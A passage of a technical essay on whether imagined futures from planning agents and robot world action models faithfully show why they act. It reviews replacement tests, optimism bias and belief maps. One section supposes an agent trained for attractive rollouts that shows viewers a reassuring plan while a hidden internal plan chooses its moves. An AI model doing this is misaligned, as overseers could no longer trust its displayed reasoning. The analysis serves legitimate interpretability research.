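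A replacement test could separate them, but designing one for Thinker takes some care. Changing only the frames on the viewer's screen would have no effect, because the agent doesn't receive them when it picks its real move. Changing only the returns would make them conflict with the agent's memory of earlier imaginary steps. An experimenter could instead change what the world model predicts so that, in the corner example, the wrong route appears to bring the box to the target. But Sokoban is deterministic, so its rules allow only one outcome for each sequence of moves.

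A better replacement would keep every predicted frame and return accurate but change which moves the agent imagines. If the agent would normally explore ways to push one box, the experimenter could use all 19 imaginary steps to explore good plans for pushing another. If the agent then pushed the second box, its choice of box would depend on what it had imagined. If it still pushed the first, the decision must have come from something else, such as the base policy. No one appears to have published this experiment with Thinker.

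### Do robots need to imagine the future?

Researchers have studied the value of imagination more closely in world action models, partly because generating video slows a robot down. *Fast-WAM* compares four versions of one policy on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The version that learned to predict video but generates none when it acts succeeded in 91.8% of trials. A version that generates video and actions together succeeded in 90.6%, and one that generates the video first succeeded in 91.3%. The fourth, trained without video prediction, succeeded in 83.8%.

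On this evidence, learning to predict video matters more than generating it during the task. The policy that skips generation also produces its actions faster, in 190 milliseconds compared with 810 for the version that generates video first.

The three versions had similar average success rates, but their results differed widely on individual tasks. In pressing a stapler, the policy without imagined video succeeded in 93.5% of trials, compared with 51% and 53.5% for the two versions with it. The order reversed in moving a stapler onto a pad, where the policy without imagined video succeeded in 70.5% of trials and the other two in 83% and 87%.

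Later studies found a much larger benefit from imagined futures, mostly in conditions that differ from training. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* uses the same basic architecture as *Fast-WAM* and varies whether the action network can access the future part of the video model. It tests the policies on familiar tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and again after changing the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions. In a third test, the policies had seen videos of the new tasks in training but had no recordings of the actions needed to perform them.

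Kapoor and colleagues trained policies on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in environments not included in it. *GlanceWAM* describes a policy that generates one image of the scene about three seconds ahead and uses it to guide several short sequences of actions. The policy was tested in simulated kitchens with layouts and objects that were new to it.

| Test | Success without a future when acting | Success with one |
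|---|---|---|
| *Fast-WAM*, RoboTwin | 91.8% | 90.6% and 91.3% |
| *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, familiar tasks | 96.85% | 97.75% |
| The same policies, changed conditions | 53.75% | 67.72% |
| Policies that had seen only videos of the new tasks | 5.90% | 69.90% |
| *GlanceWAM*, new kitchens | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, new simulated environments | 9.2% | 96.7% |

The last row compares the Fast-WAM design with one that generates video first. It covers only three tasks, with 20 trials per task at each of two settings, but the gap also appeared on a real robot, where the success rate was 13.3% without a generated future and 80.0% with one. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM policy placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never placed all three. The video-first policy placed all three in 85% of trials. *Fast-WAM*'s result still holds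 for the conditions it tested, but a robot that does well on familiar tasks without imagining the future may fail in a new room.

### Unnecessary is not the same as ignored

These comparisons test whether imagination is necessary for good performance, but a viewer watching one robot needs to know whether that robot uses the future it has imagined. *Fast-WAM*'s similar scores don't show that the versions which generate video ignore it, because one policy can depend heavily on its imagined video while another reaches the same score by a different method. Conversely, even if video prediction greatly improves a policy during training, the finished policy could still act without using the video it generates.

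In *GlanceWAM*, training a simpler version of the policy with the imagined image raised success from 64.4% to 71.5%, which shows that the image is useful. Setting the image's latent state to zero in that trained policy lowered success to 61.6%, which shows that the policy depends on the image. This was below the 64.4% achieved by the policy trained without it.

The size of this drop is hard to interpret because zeros are an implausible replacement. Training removed parts of the image's latent state with a probability of 10%, so missing information was not entirely new to the policy. But an entirely blank future may still have been unfamiliar enough to cause errors by itself.

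The researchers also kept the correct image but labelled it as showing the scene one frame ahead instead of up to three seconds ahead. Success fell to 61.8%, about as low as with no image. The policy evidently uses the image together with its labelled time, so a viewer who sees only the image is missing information that affects the robot's movement.

### Changing part of an imagined image

In a more informative experiment, *GlanceWAM* replaced one small patch of the imagined image at a time with the matching part of the present scene, so that nothing appeared to change there. This replacement is more plausible than a blank because much of a scene usually stays the same over three seconds.

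The actions shifted most when the patch covered the interaction shown in the image, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. The action network also tended to give these patches the most weight, with a correlation of 0.55. The results come from 12 situations and show where in the image the influence is strongest, but not whether an image of a different door would send the gripper there.

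The researchers varied the number of denoising steps from 1 to 30, which visibly changed the image's sharpness, but the success rates stayed between 69.8% and 71.7%. They infer that the policy uses the coarse layout of the scene. A viewer who trusts a sharp picture more than a blurred one would therefore be relying on a difference that hardly affects the robot's success rate.

### Acting before the video is finished

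*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* goes further and stops generating the video before a picture forms. The experiment used a trained policy that normally takes ten denoising steps. The video network ran for only the first few steps, and its features were then kept fixed while the action network finished.

Running more than one of the ten denoising steps improved the policy's success rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. The input for the future frames is still pure noise at the first step, yet the policy with only that step succeeded far more often than one that had no future frames to process. The action network therefore depends on something that the video model computes about the future, but hardly on the clean video that a person would watch.

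A short calculation shows why the finished video might even mislead. At the first step, the network receives only the noise $\epsilon$, the current observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, and it learns to predict $\epsilon - y$. The noise contains no information about which future $y$ will occur. The prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore

$$\epsilon - \mathbb{E}[y \mid o, \ell],$$

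and subtracting it from $\epsilon$ leaves the average of all the plausible futures. Suppose half of them show the gripper approaching a cup from the left and half from the right. The average is a blur of both, and only the later denoising steps settle on one side. If engineers ran those steps just to produce a video for the viewer, it might show an approach from the left while the action network, working from the first step, chose the right.

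Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM to avoid this vagueness without generating a video. They trained a video model that can turn noise into a future and a future back into noise. For each recorded demonstration, they found the noise that corresponds to what happened, then trained the action network on features that the model computes from this noise in one step. When the robot acts, it draws new noise, and the model again computes the features in one step.

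iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials, close to the 96.7% of the policy that generates video first. A faster variant reached 85.0% on the real robot. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a policy needs enough information to identify the relevant kind of future, but doesn't need to generate it in full.

The noise used in training had to match the demonstration. An action network trained with random noise instead succeeded in less than 3% of the simulated DROID trials. Its features represented one possible future while the recorded actions belonged to another, so it couldn't learn which actions go with which future. A policy trained on mismatched futures may make little use of the ones it later generates.

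iWAM also offers a natural way to run the replacement test. An experimenter could keep the camera image the same, draw two different noise vectors and generate the corresponding videos for comparison. If one video shows the gripper going left and the other shows it going right, the robot's movements should differ in the same way. The videos would still be observer's rollouts, but they would come from the same noise as the actions.

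### The closest thing to a replacement test

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, altered the futures inside trained robot policies while keeping other factors fixed. They first compared policies whose action networks could access the generated future with matched policies whose networks could not. Access raised success by 16.14% and 14.93% in two comparisons under changed conditions, but lowered it by 2.33% and 4.00% on familiar tasks. They note that these comparisons can't establish whether the future affects the action, because each policy was trained separately.

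One of the policies without access generates its actions first and then a video of their expected results. The video could match the robot's movements almost perfectly, but replacing it would not change those movements because the actions have already been generated.

For the policies with access, Tang and colleagues changed the future in two ways. They mixed its latent states with noise, up to an equal mixture, while preserving some of the states' overall statistics. Separately, they swapped its earlier and later parts, which their model stores in two slots.

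The strongest noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Reversing the order changed the actions by 2.30% to 2.41% on familiar tasks and reduced success by 6.08% to 11.08%. Under changed conditions, it changed the actions by 12.79% to 14.36% and reduced success by 24.24% to 32.37%. Even a small change in an action can make a gripper close in the wrong place.

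Tang and colleagues conclude that generated futures do affect these policies' actions, mainly through the order of events rather than their exact content. This is direct evidence against the idea that the policies ignore what they imagine. It is also a problem for anyone interpreting the video, since a person is likely to look for content, such as which cup the robot picks up and where it puts it.

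But the experiment may understate the importance of content. A video model learns to recover images from noise, so the policy might still extract the scene from an equal mixture of image and noise, which is different from receiving a clear image of another cup. A reversed future is also implausible, because the end of the task comes before its beginning. The fall in success shows that the reversal disrupted the robot, but not that the robot followed the reversed plan. A better test would be to give the policy a clear, plausible video of a different outcome and see whether it produces that outcome, but no published study appears to have done this with a world action model.

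The influence of an imagined future also changes during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot on five tasks, including handing over a plate and packing objects, 100 times each. They disturbed the near, middle or distant part of the imagined future and measured how often the robot still completed each stage. The middle and distant parts mattered more while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, and the near part mattered more during grasping, placing and handing over.

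In a version of the policy whose action network couldn't access the imagined future, a larger share of failures happened during the search and the approach. This fits the idea that imagination helps most before contact, although a share can rise simply because failures at other stages become rarer. The end of the video may help a viewer understand why an arm is moving across the table, but it may explain little about why the gripper has just adjusted its hold.

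### A second plan in the activations

A rollout can influence an action and still be only part of how the agent decides. Thinker's network receives a latent state of the board as well as statistics about its rollouts, and a network can learn to plan from the board alone, as DRC did. Chung and colleagues also note that an agent with memory could learn its own ways of summarising rollouts. Thinker could therefore display four sensible rollouts while a plan in its activations determines the move.

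A displayed rollout can predict an agent's actions accurately without causing them. Suppose the rollout and a hidden plan imply the same move in 95 out of 100 situations, and the agent always follows the hidden plan. The rollout would predict the move correctly 95% of the time but have no influence on it. Only the five situations where the two differ could show that the agent follows the hidden plan.

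An experimenter could look for such disagreements by training probes on Thinker's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with DRC. The probes might only recover the displayed plan, because the network has processed information about it, so the useful cases would be those where the probes indicate one box and the best rollout another. The experimenter could then change each plan separately. If replacing the rollout has no effect but editing the activations sends the agent to a different box, the hidden plan controls the choice. If both changes have an effect, the display shows one cause of the action but leaves out another.

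An engineer can inspect and alter Thinker's visible rollouts. But the network could also learn to plan internally, and no published study appears to have checked whether it does.

World action models can also choose actions without relying on the displayed future, because their action networks usually receive the current image and the instruction as well as information about the future. If the video shows the robot reaching for a red cup but the instruction asks for the blue one, the robot may still reach for the blue cup. Deliberately creating such conflicts would help measure how much the action depends on each input.

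### Training the display to look good

Developers could train a system to produce imagined futures that viewers find clear or reassuring. If they train only the decoder, the agent's actions stay the same, but the decoder may learn to draw a tidy scene whatever the latent state contains. Viewers would then learn less from the picture about the future that the agent used.

Training the agent itself on the display's appearance could weaken the link more directly. Thinker currently earns reward only from its real moves. A bonus for attractive rollouts would change the objective to

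$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{game reward}] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{display score}],$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the display counts. Suppose the agent spends five of its 19 imaginary steps on a neat rollout that has no effect on its move. If this lowers the expected game reward by 0.01 but raises the weighted display score by 0.03, training will favour it. The viewer would see a clearer plan that has less to do with the action.

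Training the rollouts for appearance would reduce game reward less for an agent that can already plan in its activations, because it depends less on the imaginary steps. Such training could therefore encourage the agent to produce rollouts that satisfy the viewer while using a hidden plan to choose its moves. This is inferred from how the objective works and has not been observed.

*GlanceWAM*'s test of image sharpness suggests that such a change could happen in robots too. If an imagined image can look visibly different with little effect on success, the task does little to stop training from changing how the image looks. Sharper textures wouldn't weaken the link between the image and the action if the layout that the policy uses stayed the same, but moving a cup in the image to a more reassuring place might.

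Rewarding accuracy is safer than rewarding appearance. Barker and Leonetti trained their translator to match descriptions of what happened, so a pleasant but false sentence would increase the loss. Even an accurate forecast may not be the one the agent used. Developers could check this by running the replacement test on the same situations before and after training. If the average distance fell from 0.55 to 0.02, the display would have lost most of its influence on the action, however accurate it had become. No published experiment appears to have trained imagined rollouts for their appearance and then measured this change in influence.

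## When the imagined future differs from what happens

An imagined future may help to explain a robot's actions even when the prediction is wrong. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that imagined a closed door when the door was open, chose an action that didn't fit the open door, and got stuck. An engineer who saw only the arm would struggle to explain the failure, but could trace it to the door by looking at the imagined frames.

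A false forecast can still faithfully show the expectation behind an agent's mistake, provided that the agent used the forecast when it acted. If it didn't, the error in the forecast and the error in the agent's movement may be unrelated.

The door could also be an intermediate case. Some policies compute the video and the actions from the same internal representation of the camera image, and an error in that representation would make both wrong. The video would then reveal the error, but correcting the video might not have freed the robot. Ruan and colleagues describe the wrong prediction as the cause of the wrong action, but they did not replace the prediction to test this.

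### Where the errors come from

How fast errors grow along a rollout depends on what each step does to the errors already present. Suppose every step adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $n$ steps, the total error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

After ten steps, the error is $10\varepsilon$ if $L$ is 1, about $26\varepsilon$ if $L$ is 1.2, and about $4.5\varepsilon$ if $L$ is 0.8. The last case describes situations where small errors shrink on their own, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Contact between objects tends to amplify small errors, since a gripper a few millimetres off may miss a handle.

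*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) describes a robot model that can serve as either a world model or a world action model. As a world model, it can generate videos of more than 20 seconds in blocks of about seven seconds, starting each new block from four frames of the video so far. In training, those frames came from real recordings, but in a long rollout the model generates nearly all of them itself, and they contain its earlier errors. Sidorov and colleagues list the resulting accumulation of errors as a limitation. When the model controls a robot, it predicts only about a second ahead before receiving a new camera image, so errors have much less time to grow.

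Unfamiliar situations cause errors even over short periods. The GreenWAM policy learned a set of simulated two-armed tasks from 50 demonstrations per task, all in tidy scenes. It succeeded in 86.98% of trials in such scenes, but in 48.10% when the simulator changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height.

A correct plan can also go wrong when the robot carries it out. Sidorov and colleagues replayed expert movements with small random errors in the joint angles. 80% of the replays succeeded with errors of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), but only 30% succeeded with errors twice as large.

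Finally, the agent may abandon the plan shown in its imagined rollout. *VideoVLA* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a world action model that generates up to 49 frames of video together with six actions. The robot carries out the first three actions, and the model then generates a new video and six new actions. If the later frames of the first video don't match what happens, the reason may be that the robot acted differently, rather than that the world model made an error, so a fair comparison has to stop at the point where the agent replanned.

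### One future or the average of many

Some mismatches come from chance, and no model could avoid them. Suppose a robot grasps a slippery cup that stays in the gripper 70% of the time. A perfect world model that samples one future will match the actual outcome in only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of attempts. A display that always shows the likelier outcome will be right 70% of the time, but it will never show the cup slipping.

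Showing several samples reveals more of the spread of possible futures, as with the 30 translated plans that Barker and Leonetti sampled from each starting state. In the cup example, eight samples have a 94% chance of including at least one slip. This works only if the model has learned the right probabilities. A model trained only on successful grasps may generate eight successes, and the viewer could mistake their agreement for certainty.

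Averaging the samples into one picture would blur the two outcomes together. An average can also look definite but be wrong. For example, if half the sampled routes pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average route goes through it.

Ruan and colleagues found that acting on an average of candidate plans lowered a robot's success rate. They sampled eight candidates at a time from two world action models, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA. Carrying out a weighted average of the candidates' actions gave success rates of 64.9% and 86.4% respectively, compared with 67.3% and 93.0% for carrying out one complete candidate. The original policies, without any such selection, also did better than the averages, succeeding in 66.6% and 90.2% of trials. They explain that an average can blend two different movements into one that fits neither, and that rotations don't average like ordinary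 numbers.

### Why the chosen plan looks too good

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated return favours plans whose returns it has overestimated, so the estimate displayed for the chosen plan tends to be too high even if the agent's estimates are right on average. The size of this effect depends on how many plans the agent compares.

Suppose $n$ plans have the same true return $G$. The model's estimate for plan $i$ is $G + s z_i$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of its errors and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimate for the winning plan is then too high by an average of

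$$s\,\mathbb{E}[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)] = s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} n\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a draw below $x$. The formula weights each value $x$ by the chance that one of the plans draws it while all the others fall below it.

The expected overestimate is 0.56$s$ for two plans, 1.03$s$ for four, and 1.87$s$ for 20. If every Sokoban plan has a true return of 3 and $s$ is 0.2, the best-looking of four plans will have an estimated return of about 3.21, and the best-looking of 20 about 3.37. The longer search makes the chosen plan look better on the screen without raising its true return.

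The effect shrinks if the true returns differ by much more than $s$, because the agent then usually chooses the plan that is actually best. It also shrinks if the plans share most of their errors. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the figures above. The shared error remains in the displayed estimate, but it shifts every plan's estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses.

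Engineers could reduce the overestimate by choosing a plan with one world model and displaying a second model's estimate of the plan's return. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate will be right on average, because its errors did not affect which plan was chosen. Two models trained on the same recordings will probably share some errors, so this would remove only part of the overestimate.

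### Imagined success and real success

Shen and colleagues tested whether VideoVLA's imagined motion resembles what the robot then does. They tracked points on the robot and the objects through the imagined video and the video of the actual attempt, matched the tracks, and calculated the average cosine similarity between them. On two simulated robots, attempts with higher similarity were more likely to succeed. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths, so this score may fail to detect when an arm moves the right way but stops short.

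They also asked people to judge the imagined videos. An imagined attempt counted as a success if it followed the instruction and had no obvious distortions or violations of physics.

| Test | Imagined success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Objects new to the robot | 84.0% | 65.2% |
| Skills learned from another robot's data | 63.4% | 48.6% |

If the judges rated the same attempts that the robot carried out, at least 18.8% of attempts with new objects looked successful in the imagined future but then failed. That is more than a fifth of the attempts that looked successful. VideoVLA generates one future at a time rather than picking the best of several, so selection can't explain the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of precise physical control, noise in the robot's movements and errors in perception.

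Ruan and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes in the models' latent space, which makes the comparison less sensitive to small differences between pixels. Their consistency score is

$$c = \exp\left(-\alpha\, d(o, \hat o)\right),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between the latent versions of the real observation $o$ and the predicted observation $\hat o$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. Because some tasks are easier to predict than others, the researchers measured each attempt against the average for its task.

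Successful attempts generally had higher consistency scores. A simple classifier that used only this score reached an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 would be chance. These figures include only the tasks in which successes had the higher average score, so they overstate how useful the score would be to someone who didn't know in advance which tasks to trust it on.

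In the excluded tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures could be more consistent than successes. Ruan and colleagues found that the robot had often stalled. With nothing moving in the scene, the model could predict the next image almost perfectly by repeating the same background, which they call background collapse. A close match between an imagined and a real video is therefore weak evidence of understanding when little happens in either.

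To allow for this, Sidorov and colleagues compared each of GreenWAM's predictions with a copy of the last real image. In successful attempts in tidy scenes, the predictions beat the copied image by a median of 9.6 decibels, which means their squared error was about nine times smaller.

### Choosing actions by consistency

The consistency score depends on the real outcome, so it normally isn't available when the robot chooses an action. Ruan and colleagues tried two ways around this. In the first, the simulator returned to the same starting state eight times and carried out each candidate plan. The robot then used the plan whose prediction had been most accurate. This raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 66.6% to 68.0%, but a real robot can't reset its surroundings after trying each plan.

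The second method needs no trial runs. It averages the eight predicted futures and picks the candidate whose predicted future is closest to that average. The idea is that averaging partly cancels out the errors in individual predictions. The success rate rose to 67.3% for Cosmos Policy and from 90.2% to 93.0% for LingBot-VA. Choosing the candidate with the highest value estimate instead gave Cosmos Policy a success rate of 67.4%.

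These gains are small for the number of trials. Cosmos Policy's results come from 1,200 trials per method, so each success rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. LingBot-VA's gain is larger, but it comes from about 500 trials per method and could still be partly due to chance.

The method may also choose badly when the sampled futures fall into groups. Suppose four futures pass an obstacle on the left, three pass it on the right, and one runs into it. The average lies close to the obstacle, so the rule would pick the future that hits it. Agreement with the average also doesn't show that a plan is good, since all eight futures could show the robot picking up the wrong cup.

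### Two failures with different causes

Sidorov and colleagues give an example of how imagined video might help locate a fault. Every time the GreenWAM policy planned, they decoded its predicted images and later compared them with what the camera recorded. In one failed attempt in a tidy scene, the robot stacked blocks in the wrong order, and the predicted images had shown the same order. In another failed attempt, with changed surroundings, the predicted images drifted away from the real scene.

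In the first case, the policy correctly predicted the effect of its actions, so an engineer would look for the fault in how it chooses actions. In the second, the engineer would start with how the policy processes the scene or predicts changes in it.

The researchers then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures of each kind. In tidy scenes, the policy had correctly imagined 19 of the 20, including a block that the gripper never released and an object dropped beside its target. In changed scenes, they traced 13 of the 20 to the policy's visual perception. With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly range from 75% to nearly 100% in tidy scenes and from 41% to 85% in changed ones.

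A second result fits the same explanation. Sidorov and colleagues compared versions of the policy with and without extra training in video prediction. The extra training raised success in changed scenes by 8.0% and made no significant difference in tidy scenes, where the policy already predicted well.

But a correct prediction doesn't rule out a fault in perception. In some of the 13 failures, the robot imagined grasping a distracting object instead of the target and then did so, apparently because the policy had mistaken one object for the other. The cause of the wrong stacking order is also unclear. The policy may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have learned the movements without linking them to the order requested.

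Sidorov and colleagues write that the policy "foresees what its actions do and still chooses the wrong ones". This may suggest more deliberation than there was, because the policy generates one future together with its actions and doesn't compare alternatives. It had no step for detecting the wrong order and rejecting the plan. Its predictions also cover only about a second, so it may have predicted the wrong order only as the arm was about to put the block down, long after picking up the wrong block first.

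A mismatch may mean that the policy misread the scene, predicted the wrong effect or decoded a good prediction badly. On a physical robot, the motors may also have failed to carry out the commands. An engineer could narrow down the cause by running the same actions in an accurate simulator. If the simulated outcome matches the imagined one, the robot probably didn't carry out the actions correctly.

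Accurate predictions were much more strongly linked to success in changed scenes than in tidy ones. In changed scenes, the success rate fell from 85% for attempts with the most accurate predictions to 27% for those with the least accurate. In tidy scenes, it stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of attempts with the largest errors. Failure could make later images harder to predict, so the researchers also judged the predictions by the first 100 steps alone. In changed scenes, attempts that began with accurate predictions still succeeded twice as often as those that began with poor ones. This doesn't prove that poor predictions caused poor actions, or the reverse, because an unfamiliar background could cause both.

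### Videos that don't follow the actions

A world model can also generate a convincing video that doesn't match the actions it was given. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested for this with 1,750 action sequences across 50 simulated tasks. Some came from expert demonstrations. The others included slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting position, the actions of trained policies, and movements sampled from the robot's full range. The researchers ran each sequence in the simulator to see what actually happened, including failures.

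They then estimated the path of the robot's grippers in the generated video and in the simulator's video, and measured the distance between the two paths, combining errors in position and rotation. For six world models trained only on expert demonstrations, this distance was 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres higher on the other actions than on the experts' own. The share of videos with obvious visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, also rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points.

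Visual quality was a poor guide to whether the motion was right. Among the expert-trained models, 95.83% of CtrlWorld's videos passed the visual checks, compared with 87.09% of Cosmos-Predict2.5's, but CtrlWorld had the larger error in the gripper's path. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors. The Motus model's average path error, for example, fell from 5.5 to 2.9 centimetres.

These results matter for displays that include rejected plans. A robot's bad plans often include actions that no expert would demonstrate, so a world model trained on expert demonstrations is least reliable for the futures that would show why a plan is bad.

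Sidorov and colleagues gave GreenWAM one starting image of a robot with some bread and scaled the recorded movement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the video GreenWAM generated for no movement, the bread stayed on the table. In the other three, the bread ended up on the plate. Half the recorded movement would presumably not have taken it there, but the researchers did not test this on a robot.

### A bias towards success

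Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this tendency optimism bias and define it as the probability that a world model shows a task succeeding when the actions should make it fail:

$$\text{OB} = P(\text{imagined success} \mid \text{actions that lead to failure}).$$

This bias can affect an agent that considers only one plan, unlike the overestimate caused by selection. To measure it, Yang and colleagues kept the starting image the same but took actions that complete a task and altered them in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object too early or moving the hand past it. Models that take text instead of motor commands received a description of the same failure.

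The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training data in which nearly every attempt succeeds. In their account, a model combines a general expectation about the scene with the evidence from the actions:

$$p(\hat v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o, a),$$

where $\hat v$ is the imagined video, $o$ is the starting image and $a$ is the actions. Suppose the scene alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and the weak grip makes failure five times as likely as success. The model would still show success with probability 19/24, or 79%.

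Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of several world models, and nine of them showed the failure in less than half of the cases where they should have. Further training on successful demonstrations raised the rate at which the smaller version of DreamDojo showed ordinary tasks being completed from 14% to 92%, but it lowered the share of failures the model showed from 48.7% to 23.1%. Larger models were no better at showing failures. The larger DreamDojo showed just 12.8% of them, both before and after the same training.

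The models that take text may have had an easier test than those that take motor commands, because a text description may state the failure outright, while a motor command only implies it. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model, too few for small differences between models to mean much. An earlier pilot with human judges is harder to use, because the paper gives two different bias rates for the same model, 62.1% in the text and 35.7% in the table.

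GreenWAM correctly imagined most of its own failures in tidy scenes, even though its policy learned from successful demonstrations, so the bias is not inevitable. But its predictions cover only about a second, and a prediction that starts with a block already in the wrong place may be unlikely to show success. With Yang and colleagues' altered actions, by contrast, a model has to predict a failure from a scene where nothing has gone wrong yet.

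When a model is biased towards showing success, its predictions of failure can be more informative than its predictions of success. If half of a robot's plans would fail, the smaller DreamDojo, after its extra training, would show success for 92% of the good plans and 76.9% of the bad ones. A plan shown succeeding would then have a 54% chance of working, barely better than the 50% chance before watching the video, whereas a plan shown failing would have a 74% chance of failing.

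## What a rollout leaves out about the reasons for an action

A rollout shows what the agent expects to happen, but not whether or why the agent prefers that future to another. Even a rollout that predicts every frame correctly can therefore fail to explain the action.

People who ask about behaviour usually want the reasons for it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) notes that the explanations people look for generally refer to goals, desires or rewards. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Such questions can apply to an agent even if it has no desires in the human sense. Here, an agent prefers one plan to another if its way of choosing favours the first, for example because the first has a higher rollout return.

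### A chosen plan that achieves nothing on screen

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 compares two plans of three steps each.

| | Predicted rewards | Value estimate at the end | Rollout return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 |
| Plan B | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.46 |

The agent chooses plan B because it has the higher return. In Sokoban, the frames of plan A might end with a box on its target, while those of plan B end with the player standing beside a box that hasn't moved. A viewer who saw only the frames would probably think the agent had made a mistake.

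Printing the predicted rewards beside the frames makes the choice look even stranger, since plan A earns 1 and plan B earns nothing. The value estimate explains the choice, because the agent predicts future rewards worth 2 after plan B's last frame. The agent would switch to plan A only if that estimate fell below about 1.11.

The rejected plan is informative too. A viewer who sees both plans can tell that the agent gave up a box on its target and that it preferred plan B by 0.65. A viewer who saw only plan B, with its return of 1.46, couldn't tell whether the agent had passed up a reward for it or had found nothing better.

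These additions show what the agent prefers among the plans it considered, but they don't explain why the value estimate is 2. A value estimate predicts total reward, and very different futures can produce the same total. The estimate might reflect a reward of 2 on the next step, 0.2 on every step from then on, or a 10% chance of 20. It might also be an error left over from training that doesn't correspond to any reward.

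A longer rollout only delays the problem. Each extra step replaces the final estimate with a predicted reward and a discounted estimate from one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the final estimate's weight takes 22 steps to fall below a tenth. With Thinker's discount factor of 0.97, it takes 76 steps, but Thinker's rollouts stop after five.

Engineers can also split the estimate by type of reward, a method that Yau and colleagues credit to Juozapaitis and colleagues. The 2 might be 2.5 for placing boxes minus 0.5 for the moves this takes. The viewer would then know which type of reward favours plan B, but not which future events would produce that reward.

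### Recording what the agent learns to expect

Yau and colleagues' method supplies those missing events. It is the discounted tally of future states that they record alongside each Q-value during training, which they call a belief map. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the map $H(s,a)$ has one entry for each state and action that might follow. Ordinary Q-learning and the belief map use matching updates:

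$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The map $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Each experience that changes the Q-value therefore changes the map in the same proportion. The map doesn't affect what the agent learns to do.

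Suppose the 2 at the end of plan B stands for a reward of 2 on the fourth action. After enough training, the map for plan B's first action has entries of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the four actions. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward (0, 0, 0 and 2) and adding the results gives 1.458, the same as plan B's return. A display could then show that the whole value comes from the fourth action, even though that action lies beyond the last frame.

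Yau and colleagues prove that this agreement holds throughout training:

$$\sum_{x} H(s,a)[x]\;R[x] = Q(s,a),$$

where $x$ runs over all states and actions and $R[x]$ is the reward for each. The proof requires the agent to store its Q-values in a table, the table and the belief map to start at zero, and the reward to depend only on the present state and action. Blackjack breaks the last condition because the dealer's hand is uncertain, so the researchers added four extra states, such as "stuck and won", to restore it.

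Deep networks start from random weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Yau and colleagues still obtained useful approximate maps for a deep Q-learning agent, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to misread an agent's intention and cause harm when they try to correct it. Every agent described so far that runs rollouts uses deep networks, so a belief map added to one would carry the same risk.

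They also argue that nobody can, in general, recover such explanations from an already trained agent. Their proof uses the tie between two equally good routes described in the first section. One tie is enough to rule out a method that always works, but it doesn't show how often a method would fail. Exact ties may be uncommon, but near ties have much the same effect. If one route is worth 2 and the other 1.99, an error of 0.01 in the estimate hides the difference.

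But a trained network contains much more than its values, and Bush and colleagues decoded DRC's plans from its activations after training. So the result is a good reason to record expectations during training, but it doesn't rule out finding them later by other means.

### Comparing two expectations

Belief maps also help to explain why an agent rejected an action. Yau and colleagues subtract the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one:

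$$H(s,a^0) - H(s,a^1).$$

Under the conditions of the proof, the difference between the two Q-values equals the sum of the result's entries, each multiplied by its reward. A viewer can therefore trace the preference to particular future events.

They tried this on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. In one position, the maps showed two equally good routes, an example of the tie in their proof. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in the same state.

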